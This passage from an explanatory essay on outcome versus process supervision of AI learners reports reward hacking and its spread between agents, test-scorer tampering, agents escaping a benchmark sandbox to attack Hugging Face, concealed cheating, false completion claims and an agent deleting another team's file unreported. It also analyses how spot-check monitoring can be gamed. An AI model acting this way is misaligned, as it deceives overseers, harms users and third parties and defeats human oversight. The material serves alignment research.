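Here $b$ is what the shopper believes after the conversation, and $p$ is the probability of each set of facts according to a source that the conversation can't influence. Suppose the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 90% convinced and buys it. The immediate rating is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a rating of 0, so the lie scores higher. Once the shopper knows the facts, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

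Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences because exposing real people to bad purchases for training would be costly and raise ethical problems. They argue that the simulation can be imperfect as long as it is independent of what the chatbot said. If the simulator wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K resolution, the lie scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than honesty, and the chatbot can't raise the 20% by talking to the shopper. In this example, the lie would score better than honesty only if the simulator put the chance of 8K resolution above 50%.

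They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who had to choose products with hidden features:

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. But people who used the first chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

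This comparison isolates the cause better than most, although a language model provided the training ratings. The chatbot had the correct specifications in its table, so its false claims were closer to concealment than to an undetected error. But both versions learned from feedback on the end result. The improvement came from more information about that result, and the evaluator never examined how the chatbot arrived at its advice.

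Delaying the rating helps only if the evaluator learns something new in the meantime. Parents who wait a week before rating the cleaning will give the same mark unless somebody has moved the sofa and seen what is under it. In the test with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a chatbot that talked someone out of buying a suitable product would not have been marked down. Liang and colleagues also expect tasks with long chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations.

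### Fooling an automatic test

Companies that train models to write code often use automatic tests as the evaluator. The test program typically checks a number that the code returns when it exits, where 0 means success. Code that exits immediately and returns 0 can pass without any test having run. Another trick is to redefine "equal" so that any answer the code gives counts as equal to the one the test expects.

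In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, and others at Anthropic (2025) studied what happens when a model learns to cheat in this way. They first taught the model about such tricks, in one version by mixing invented papers and blog posts into its training text. They then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that were vulnerable to the tricks.

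When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. It then received ordinary RLHF safety training, in which evaluators rated its responses to chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled those chats, but the bad behaviour persisted when it carried out tasks as an agent.

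The study mainly shows how far the damage can spread once a model has learned to cheat. It doesn't show how often a model rewarded for passing tests would find the tricks by itself, because the researchers had told this one about them. It also doesn't compare rewarding a model for passing tests with rewarding it for sound work.

### Cheating rates in current models

Models on sale in late 2026 still cheat, though at very different rates. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged each model's cheating rate across them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

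*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

Small differences in the ranking mean little because the uncertainty is large. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Large differences are more informative, especially between models from the same company. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in capable models. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so its results can't show which part of training raised or lowered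 the rate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it tested for such behavior. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find a hidden item while staying within set limits. The institute counted a shortcut as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and definitions differ.

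According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and the researchers suspect the cause is how the models were trained and aligned. That fits the argument about end-result feedback, but the tests don't separate the effect of that feedback from other possible causes. A company could have caused the same behaviour by giving a model bad examples or by failing to teach it which rules mattered.

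### When a teammate's cheat gets through

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

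In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used controlled conditions to study how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

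When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 out of 68 cheated.

This experiment comes close to directly testing what happens when an agent is told that only the apparent result counts. But the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it shows how trained models respond to a description of the evaluator, not what repeated rewards would have taught them or whether earlier training had made them so responsive.

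From the second round onwards, each agent could see the code that its teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
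| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

An accepted cheat might spread because it looks like permission or because it shows the next agent how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, though the code shown was the same. But rejection didn't stop the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

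Accepting a cheat can do more harm than giving one undeserved rating, because other agents may copy it. Catching the cheat may not prevent this if other agents can still see it. Warnings from honest teammates helped, but much less once the tests had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 82% of agents still copied a cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. In a separate experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

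Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread between neighbouring agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

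### What the learner knew

Vaid's agents had read the rule they broke, and their written reasoning often justified breaking it by noting that earlier cheats had been accepted. They therefore broke the rule knowingly, but they weren't quite hiding it, because their code stayed in the shared record for teammates to read. They gained a pass from an evaluator that checked only the tests.

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the agent knew that the other team needed the file, it concealed a known mistake. If it never checked, it failed to look for a problem and had no specific mistake to report.

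Asking a model afterwards doesn't always reveal whether it cheated. In the AI Security Institute's tests, most models would not admit to doing anything wrong. They may have been hiding it, or they may not have regarded their shortcuts as cheating. CyberScoop reports that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong even when a user challenged them, which gives the second explanation some support.

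Active steps to avoid detection are stronger evidence of knowledge than silence or denial. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and also tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. METR collected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common such behaviour is or what kind of training causes it.

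A model can learn in training to hide its cheating even when the evaluator is trying to discourage cheating. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which a penalty applied only to a model's final actions led it to conceal its reward hacking. The concealed cheating carried over to tasks the model had not seen. This is more direct evidence about the effects of training than the cheating rates of finished models.

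The robot hand did not need to represent its grader to end up in front of the camera, but a learner can also aim at the rating itself. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model could recognise that its work was poor and still submit it because the grader would approve.

A model may only partly recognise that it has misbehaved. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to failures in the company's own security and partly to two problems in the models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, in which a model argues itself into a convenient conclusion. A model that has persuaded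 itself that a shortcut is allowed may sincerely report that it did nothing wrong, so such cases are difficult for researchers who want to train models to confess.

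## What watching the work reveals, and how work is staged for the watcher

An evaluator who has seen the work doesn't have to rely on the learner's account of it. If a robot fails to scrub a stain out of a rug and turns the rug round to cover it, an evaluator who sees only the finished room will rate it 9, the same as if the rug were clean. An evaluator who watches the episode on film sees the robot hide the stain and can rate the episode accurately.

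An evaluator who sees less of the work can distinguish only some of the cases. Suppose the evaluator has only a log of when the robot's scrubbing brush was running, instead of a film. The evaluator can detect a robot that covers stains at once, because the rug couldn't have come clean without scrubbing. But the evaluator can't detect a robot that scrubs, fails and then covers the stain, because a robot that succeeded would leave the same log. A robot that ran its brush in mid-air before turning the rug would also go undetected.

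Logs do have one big advantage over film, which is that a program can read all of them. A person has to watch film, and usually has time for only some of it.

### How much of the work to watch

A spot check means watching the process in a randomly chosen share of episodes. Suppose the evaluator watches a share $p$ and rates those episodes at their true value, and rates the others by looking at the finished room as before. The robot's three plans then earn these average ratings:

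| Plan | Average rating | Average rating with a 10-point penalty for hiding that the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub and leave the result in view | 6.2 + 0.6p | 6.2 + 0.6p |
| Cover the stain at once | 9 − 9p | 9 − 19p |
| Scrub, then cover the stain if scrubbing fails | 9 − 3p | 9 − 7p |

Without a penalty, honest scrubbing beats covering immediately when the evaluator watches more than 29% of episodes, and beats covering only the failures when the evaluator watches more than 78%. The penalty lowers these thresholds to 14% and 37%.

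It may seem odd that the milder trick takes more watching to defeat. The reason is that the required share depends on how much the trick gains in unwatched episodes and how much it loses in watched ones:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{apparent value gained}}{\text{apparent value gained} + \text{true value lost} + \text{average penalty when watched}}$$

Both tricks gain 2.8 points of apparent value over honest scrubbing. Covering at once loses 6.8 points of true value, so the share is 2.8 / 9.6, or 29%. Covering only the failures loses only 0.8 points, so the share is 2.8 / 3.6, or 78%. A trick that did almost no harm would remain advantageous under almost any amount of watching. Hiding only the failures is still a problem, because it deprives the evaluator of exactly the cases that need attention.

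A heavier penalty lets the evaluator watch less often. The robot hides something in only 40% of its episodes, so a 10-point penalty lowers its score by an average of 4 points per watched episode. To reduce the share of episodes the evaluator has to watch to 10%, the penalty would have to be 61 points, about six times the value of a clean rug.

These figures assume that the robot can't tell when the evaluator is watching. If it can, it does best to scrub honestly when watched and cover its failures at other times. This earns 6.8 in watched episodes and 9 in the rest, which beats consistent honesty unless the evaluator watches every episode, with or without the penalty. Evaluators can avoid revealing which episodes they will watch by recording them all and choosing afterwards.

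The figures also hold only if the evaluator pays attention. If half of all viewings are too careless to catch anything, the evaluator has to watch twice as many episodes, which is 74% of them with the penalty. Without the penalty, even watching every episode would not stop the robot from covering its failures.

### Testing the finished work

Looking under the sofa would catch a covered stain just as well as watching the film, so the required shares are the same. Looking under the sofa probably also takes less time.

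Some task results can't be judged by looking alone, and someone has to handle them. Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, give the example of tugging at a table leg to find out whether it is well attached. They trained robots to perform tests of this kind. In simulation, one robot had to lock a door whose latch was out of view, and another had to stack three identical-looking blocks with the heaviest at the bottom. A third, physical robot had to tighten a screw.

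For each task, Huang and colleagues first trained a robot on how the result looked. They then gave a second learner examples of properly finished work, along with the first robot's failures, and rewarded it for finding a way to tell them apart. Depending on the task, it learned to pull the door, poke the bottom block or gently try to loosen the screw. Finally, they trained the first robot again, with the outcome of this test as part of its reward.

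| Training | Door locked | Stable tower | Screw tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for how the result looked | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Rewarded for passing a physical test as well | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| The same, and allowed to test its own work and try again | 96% | 88% | 99% |

The last row applies to the robot after training as well as during it. If a test is good enough to rate the robot's work, the robot can also use it to detect that it hasn't finished a task.

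These robots still learned from feedback on end results, and nobody rated how they turned the handle or lifted the blocks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for inspecting results properly. But the block-stacking test needed 7,000 examples of good towers, partly because even a stable tower can fall when a robot pokes it. A test also finds only the kind of fault it probes for. Pulling on a door shows whether it is locked, but not whether the robot scratched the paint or left the key with a stranger for an hour.

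### Faults behind successful results

AI agents that work on a computer leave a record of every command, so researchers can grade the same run twice, once by its result and once by the whole record. Several groups did this in 2026.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied agents that handled customers' requests for an airline and an online shop. They used GPT-5 to check each transcript against the company's rules. A success counted only if the agent had followed the rules and described them correctly, done what it told the customer it had done, reported the data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed this test, depending on the model and the type of business. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only the result counted (68% to 61%), but lower when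 conduct counted too (16% to 27%).

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure from a later version of the same customer-service test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, earned a perfect score in 58 runs, but it broke procedure at least once in 48 of them, for example by skipping a required confirmation.

Yet *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found few violations behind successful results on the airline tasks in that later version. In one set of runs, 1 of 152 successes broke a rule, and in another, 10 of 189 did. This is mainly because the ordinary test compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails anyway. Violations were more common on another test, in which agents handle things like email and bank accounts, where 71 of 570 successful runs contained one.

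How much misconduct a good result conceals depends on how thoroughly the result is already checked and on what counts as misconduct. Reading the record may help little if the evaluator cares only about forbidden changes to a database, but it can help a lot if the evaluator also cares whether the agent told the customer the truth, because a false statement leaves no trace in the database.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFTBench*, measured more directly what each kind of view adds. Their agents managed NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something and who may use it. One grader examined only the final state, another compared the final state with the initial one, and a third replayed the whole record. Wang and colleagues planted violations in correct solutions and counted how many each grader caught:

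| Planted violation | Number | Final state only | Start and end compared | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving property that should have stayed put | 285 | 6 | 285 | 285 |
| Granting a permission, then withdrawing it | 254 | 0 | 15 | 254 |
| Making a change before asking a necessary question | 13 | 0 | 12 | 13 |

If someone grants a permission during a task and revokes it before finishing, the final state may be correct, even though whoever held the permission could have misused it in the meantime. No inspection of the final state can reveal this, so temporary permissions are a clear case for examining the process.

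In the agents' own work, however, such cases were rare. Across 3,195 real episodes, the final-state grader accepted only 63 that the full grader rejected. A grader that compared the start state with the end state missed 23. Most of the agents' failures were plain wrong decisions that any of the graders could catch, such as reporting that they had finished when they should have asked the user something. The full grader is also unusually easy to run here, because a blockchain keeps an exact record that a program can replay.

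### Robots that reach the goal carelessly

Physical work leaves a less convenient record, but simulators can supply one. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In simulated kitchens, each robot broke at least one safety rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. The rules limit, for example, how hard the robot presses on the furniture and how far it tilts what it is carrying.

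Some of the rules are strict. Moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, so a robot that nudges the salt gets the same mark as one that slams a bottle into a shelf. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure how severe each robot's worst violation was. Evaluators who score the process need a scale like this, or they will train a robot to avoid trivial faults as strongly as serious ones.

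Fan and colleagues then used the safety labels for training. This is one of the few cases here in which judgements of the process changed a learner's behaviour. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. The labels came from a simulator that measures every force exactly, whereas a person watching a video would have to guess the forces.

A proper inspection at the end would also reveal much of the harm in such tasks. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object in its simulated homes a health score, which starts at 100 and falls when the robot drops, crushes, overheats or wets the object. Its 32 household tasks include shortcuts that reach the goal by damaging something. The damage is still there when the robot stops, and the usual test misses it only because it checks that the cup is on the shelf without checking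 the cup for cracks.

### Who does the watching

A person or program has to read all these records. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of GPT-5's findings by hand and agreed with 89% of them. They also checked all 131 successful airline cases in which GPT-5 had found a fault, and confirmed about 94%. Neither check measures how many faults GPT-5 missed.

Video is harder to judge than text. *SafeCasa* (2026), which trains AI models to recognise unsafe behaviour in household robots, concludes that detecting it reliably remains difficult. Human judges don't always agree. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited the records of agents that had passed various tests and assessed whether each pass was earned. Two of the researchers independently judged 39 records and disagreed about five. The same person was harsher every time, so a learner's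 rating could depend on which of them was watching.

The audit also found that the share of passes gained by cheating rose over several generations of models, then dropped sharply in the newest ones. An evaluator who always does the same amount of checking will therefore sometimes do too little and sometimes too much.

### An evaluation form

A person who has seen the process can still fail to use what they saw if the only question on their form is "Is the room clean?" The form below covers more, and its entries describe an episode in which the robot failed to remove the stain and then hid it.

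| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the robot do? List its actions in order, including anything it moved or threw away. | Scrubbed the stain for six minutes. Turned the rug round. Pushed the sofa over one end. |
| What went wrong, and how did the robot respond? | The stain didn't come out. The robot put it out of sight. |
| What could you not see? | The floor behind the sofa. The hall, for ten minutes. |
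| Is the room clean? | It looks clean, but the rug is still stained. |

The first entry lets the evaluator check the robot's own report, which matters because agents often claim more than they have achieved. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) compared agents' messages with their logs on a set of everyday computer tasks. In 27.4% of runs, the agent said it had finished when it hadn't, or described an action it had never taken. The figure rose to 61.4% when the researchers added complications, such as a misleading email or a failed command.

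The second question asks about the response as well as the mistake, because the rating should often depend on the response. *DRACO* (2026), which uses AI-written scoring guides to train agents, looks at whether an agent notices its errors and adjusts or keeps repeating the same failed approach, and whether its stated plan matches what it does. On the cleaning form, a failed scrub that the robot leaves in view should lower the rating far less than one that it hides.

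The third question keeps the evaluator from assuming that what they didn't see was fine. Ten missing minutes in the hall don't prove that anything happened there, but they show where to look. The evaluator may also need to look beyond the cleaning. *SafeStage* (2026) tests robots on hazards present before the robot starts, hazards that arise while it works, and hazards that remain after it reaches the goal. A wet floor next to a power cable belongs to the last group.

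Filling in the form takes much longer than answering one question, and the evaluator has to watch the film first. This is practical for a share of episodes, so the thresholds of 14% and 37% apply again. The form helps make the penalty possible because it separates hiding from failing.

### Performing for the watcher

A learner rated on what the evaluator sees can raise its ratings by changing what the evaluator sees. Emmons gave Filan an example from the same childhood chore, cleaning the house. A child carries the broom through the living room on every trip, even when that isn't the shortest way, so that the parents will see it. The cleaning takes longer and the parents can't watch television in peace, but they think better of the child's work.

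In Emmons's other example, a robot washes dishes in a room without a camera, then comes out holding a clean porcelain plate to prove it did the job. This wastes time, leaves the plate in the wrong place and risks breaking it. Similarly, a child who is vacuuming can follow the parents from room to room to be seen working. The house gets no cleaner than it would by another route, the parents hear the noise wherever they go, and the rooms they seldom enter stay dirty.

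These are cases of overjustification, and the rug example shows how far it can go. Suppose the robot can drag the rug into the living room and scrub it in front of the parents, which annoys them by $c$ points. They then know that a clean rug is really clean, so they give it 10 instead of 9. The display earns an average of 6.8 − $c$, while equally honest scrubbing out of sight earns 6.2. Training therefore favours the display over scrubbing out of sight whenever $c$ is less than 0.6.

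The more the parents suspect hidden stains, the more the robot will stage its work for them. If they thought that 30% of clean-looking rooms hid a stain, the robot could annoy them by up to 1.8 points and still get a higher rating than it would without the display. This is the optimistic case, because it assumes that they notice the display's drawbacks. If the display used up time or battery power without their knowledge, they would rate it 6.8 however wasteful it was.

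Besides causing wasted effort, watching the process gives the agent something else it can make look better than it is. In a log, running a brush in mid-air looks the same as scrubbing. An agent can also run checks and ignore the results, because an evaluator who skims the record will see that it ran them. Lang and colleagues' theorem still applies, since it covers any view that leaves the evaluator unsure of the true value. Watching therefore removes the incentive to mislead only if the evaluator can tell from what they see how good the work was. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to fake diligence instead of results.

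### Judging the action without the result

Watching can also make people worse at their work, even when they have nothing to hide. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, models an expert who wants to appear able and an employer who may see the expert's actions, their results, or both. If the employer sees the actions, the expert may ignore useful private information and do what an able expert would be expected to do.

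Suppose that 80% of stains need scrubbing and 20% need a solvent, and that the right treatment always works. A cleaner looks at the stain and gets a hunch about which treatment it needs. Skilled cleaners' hunches are always right, and unskilled cleaners' are right 85% of the time. Half of all cleaners are skilled, but nobody, including the cleaners themselves, knows which half.

When a cleaner has a hunch that a stain needs solvent, the hunch is right about three times in four, so the cleaner should use solvent. But unskilled cleaners have this hunch more often than skilled ones, 29% of the time against 20%, because they sometimes mistake a common stain for a rare one. An employer who sees only the choice of treatment will therefore think a cleaner who uses solvent has a 41% chance of being skilled, and one who scrubs has a 53% chance. A cleaner who cares about their reputation will scrub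 even when they think the stain needs solvent.

The problem disappears in this example if the employer also sees whether the stain came out. Choosing the wrong treatment would then reveal a lack of skill, so the cleaner does best to follow the hunch. Prat likewise found that information about actions and information about consequences can complement each other.

Ratings can affect an AI model in training the way career concerns affect a person. If evaluators mark each action by how a competent cleaner normally behaves, the model will learn to behave normally, even when it has detected something they missed. This is a reason to keep the question about the finished room on the form.

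Experiments with people disagree about whether it is better to hold them accountable for their reasoning or their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people made better judgements when they expected to explain how they had reached them. Expecting their results to be assessed didn't help in the same way. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues studied more than a thousand people who forecast world events over ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those who answered for their reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge to others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning alone.

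Forecasting is well suited to being judged by results, because the event either happens or doesn't, the forecaster can't hide the outcome, and outcomes arrive often enough for people to learn from them. The study therefore doesn't weaken the case for watching a robot that can hide stains, but it does count against replacing good measures of results with judgements of method.

Evaluators also find it hard to judge a method fairly once they know how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate other people's decisions, including a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking more highly if the patient lived than if the patient died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. Yet when asked, they said the outcome shouldn't affect such ratings.

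An honest robot's scrubbing fails 40% of the time through no fault of its own. An evaluator who has already seen the stain may decide that the robot scrubbed badly, and mark it down for its method as well as its result. Evaluators could reduce this bias by filling in the first entry on the form, about what the robot did, before they see the finished room. Alternatively, one person could judge the film and another the room.

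### The price of caution

Emmons told Filan that overjustification is more like a tax on refusing to trust an AI system blindly than a new danger. If people want proof that the system hasn't done something terrible out of sight, somebody has to put in the effort to supply it. Overjustification also shows that training on appearances doesn't push only towards deception, since a learner that has done good work gains by letting people know.

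Filan added that someone worried about an AI system might like it to take pains to keep them informed, especially if they have to design the next one. He compared this to what economists call costly signalling, in which people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that, unlike in costly signalling, the learner gets the higher rating but the evaluator bears the loss.

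The size of the tax depends partly on who decides what the evaluator sees. The child with the broom chooses when to walk past the parents, but under random spot checks the robot can't choose when it is watched, and part of the work it does without a display still gets proper credit. If the evaluator watches a fraction $p$ of episodes, honest scrubbing without a display earns 6.2 + 0.6$p$, so a display is worth staging only if the loss from staging it is less than 0.6(1 − $p$). When the evaluator watches 37% of episodes, that limit falls from 0.6 to about 0.38.

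The display may also be unnecessary after training. Emmons suggested that a training method could use people's ratings to work out the value of each state of the world separately. Those values might show that the parents like clean dishes but dislike having plates waved at them, and the robot could then wash up without coming out to show them. This would work only if the ratings contained enough information to separate the value of clean dishes from the value of being shown them.

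### When a helpful assistant limits the view

Hiding things is not always a sign of bad intentions. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show that penalising every action that reduces what evaluators see would sometimes punish a perfectly helpful assistant. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what that is. In the partially observable version, each may also see only part of the world. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action that shows them less than another action with otherwise identical effects.

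The best assistant often lets the person see its failures. In one example, an assistant can install CUDA with or without logging the result, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With the log, they run it only when CUDA works, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches the log on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes.

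The result changes when the assistant has information the person lacks. Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which of them are compatible with the other software. If it can't speak, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. This shows the person less, but it leads them to a version that works. A person who knew that the assistant always filtered the list this way could also infer that the versions shown are compatible.

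An assistant can also help by leaving out detail that would cause mistakes. Emmons and colleagues imagine a person choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary gives only which setting is better. Under the choice formula with β = 1, people often choose wrongly when the difference is just one point, so they average 3.86 points with the manual. With the summary, they see a choice between an expected 4 and 0, and average 3.93.

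A third, less comfortable motive is that an assistant may want to learn what the person prefers so that it can choose for them later. If their choice among the available options wouldn't reveal this, the assistant can disguise one option and see which they pick. The person makes a slightly worse choice now because they were misled, but gets better service later.

Letting the assistant speak removes much of the need for this. Emmons and colleagues prove that if it can freely send the person any message, there is always a best strategy in which it never interferes just to share what it knows. It can leave the list complete and say which versions work. If the person can also tell the assistant their preferences, it no longer has to disguise options to learn those preferences. Evaluators can therefore be stricter about hiding if they give the assistant an easy way to explain itself. But reading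 messages takes time and people can misunderstand them, so a short, honest summary may be more useful to an evaluator than a complete record.

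## Scoring each action without credit for later results

An evaluator can mark a robot down for limiting what the evaluator sees and still train it to do so. Suppose a robot can close the door before cleaning the stained rug. The evaluator sees no reason to close it, so closing it scores −1 and leaving it open scores 0. Behind a closed door, the robot can scrub the rug, cover the stain if scrubbing fails, and get a 9 for the finished room. With the door open, the evaluator sees the same work and gives it an average of 6.

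| First action | Score for the action | Later rating of the room | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the door | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If each action gets credit only for its own score, the robot chooses between −1 for closing the door and 0 for leaving it open, so it leaves the door open. It then has no reason to cover the stain either, because an evaluator who can see into the room gives honest scrubbing an average of 6.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would still teach the robot to close the door, as with the child who turned down the lights, because it goes by the total score, and the closed door's total of 8 is more than 6.8.

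Much of what people call process supervision adds scores for individual steps but still trains the AI on the total. An evaluator could still protect the view by making the penalty for closing the door larger than 3 points, but they would have to realise that the door affects later ratings, and roughly by how much. When later ratings don't count, a penalty of a hundredth of a point is enough, and the evaluator can give it just because closing the door seems pointless.

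### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to be present, because Arthur relies on predictions of his ratings.

Hugh's ratings take account of consequences, so Arthur can still carry out long plans, as long as Hugh would understand why each step is useful. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepts that the less able of the two limits how well Arthur can perform, but argues that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because Hugh's imagined deliberation can last for hours and draw on computers and assistants. Hugh can also rate small decisions, such as which lines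 of play to examine, instead of the final move.

Christiano expects mistakes in the set-up to do less harm when an agent is rated on each action than when it pursues a specified goal. If Hugh, the evaluator, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, becomes a careless worker, and someone soon notices. An agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem, whereas Arthur has one only if Hugh would approve of hiding it.

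The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur doesn't drive. An evaluator who only marks steps as right or wrong can't convey how much worse some mistakes are than others.

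### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a training method and tested it. MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent acts, and the evaluator scores the action without seeing what comes of it. The training algorithm then makes that action more or less likely, using that score alone. The quantities that the two kinds of training try to increase at step $i$ are

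$$\text{Ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later scores count for less. In MONA, $r^I_i$ is the action's immediate worth, and $r^A_i$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Training supplies foresight only through this estimate. Suppose the robot could fetch a stain remover from the garage, which takes time and has an immediate score of −1. The evaluator knows that the remover raises the chance of getting the stain out from 60% to 90%, and so raises the expected value of honest scrubbing from 6.8 to 9.2. They add the 2.4-point difference as approval, which brings the total to 1.4, and the robot learns to fetch the remover. Closing the door gets no bonus because the evaluator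 can't see how it would help.

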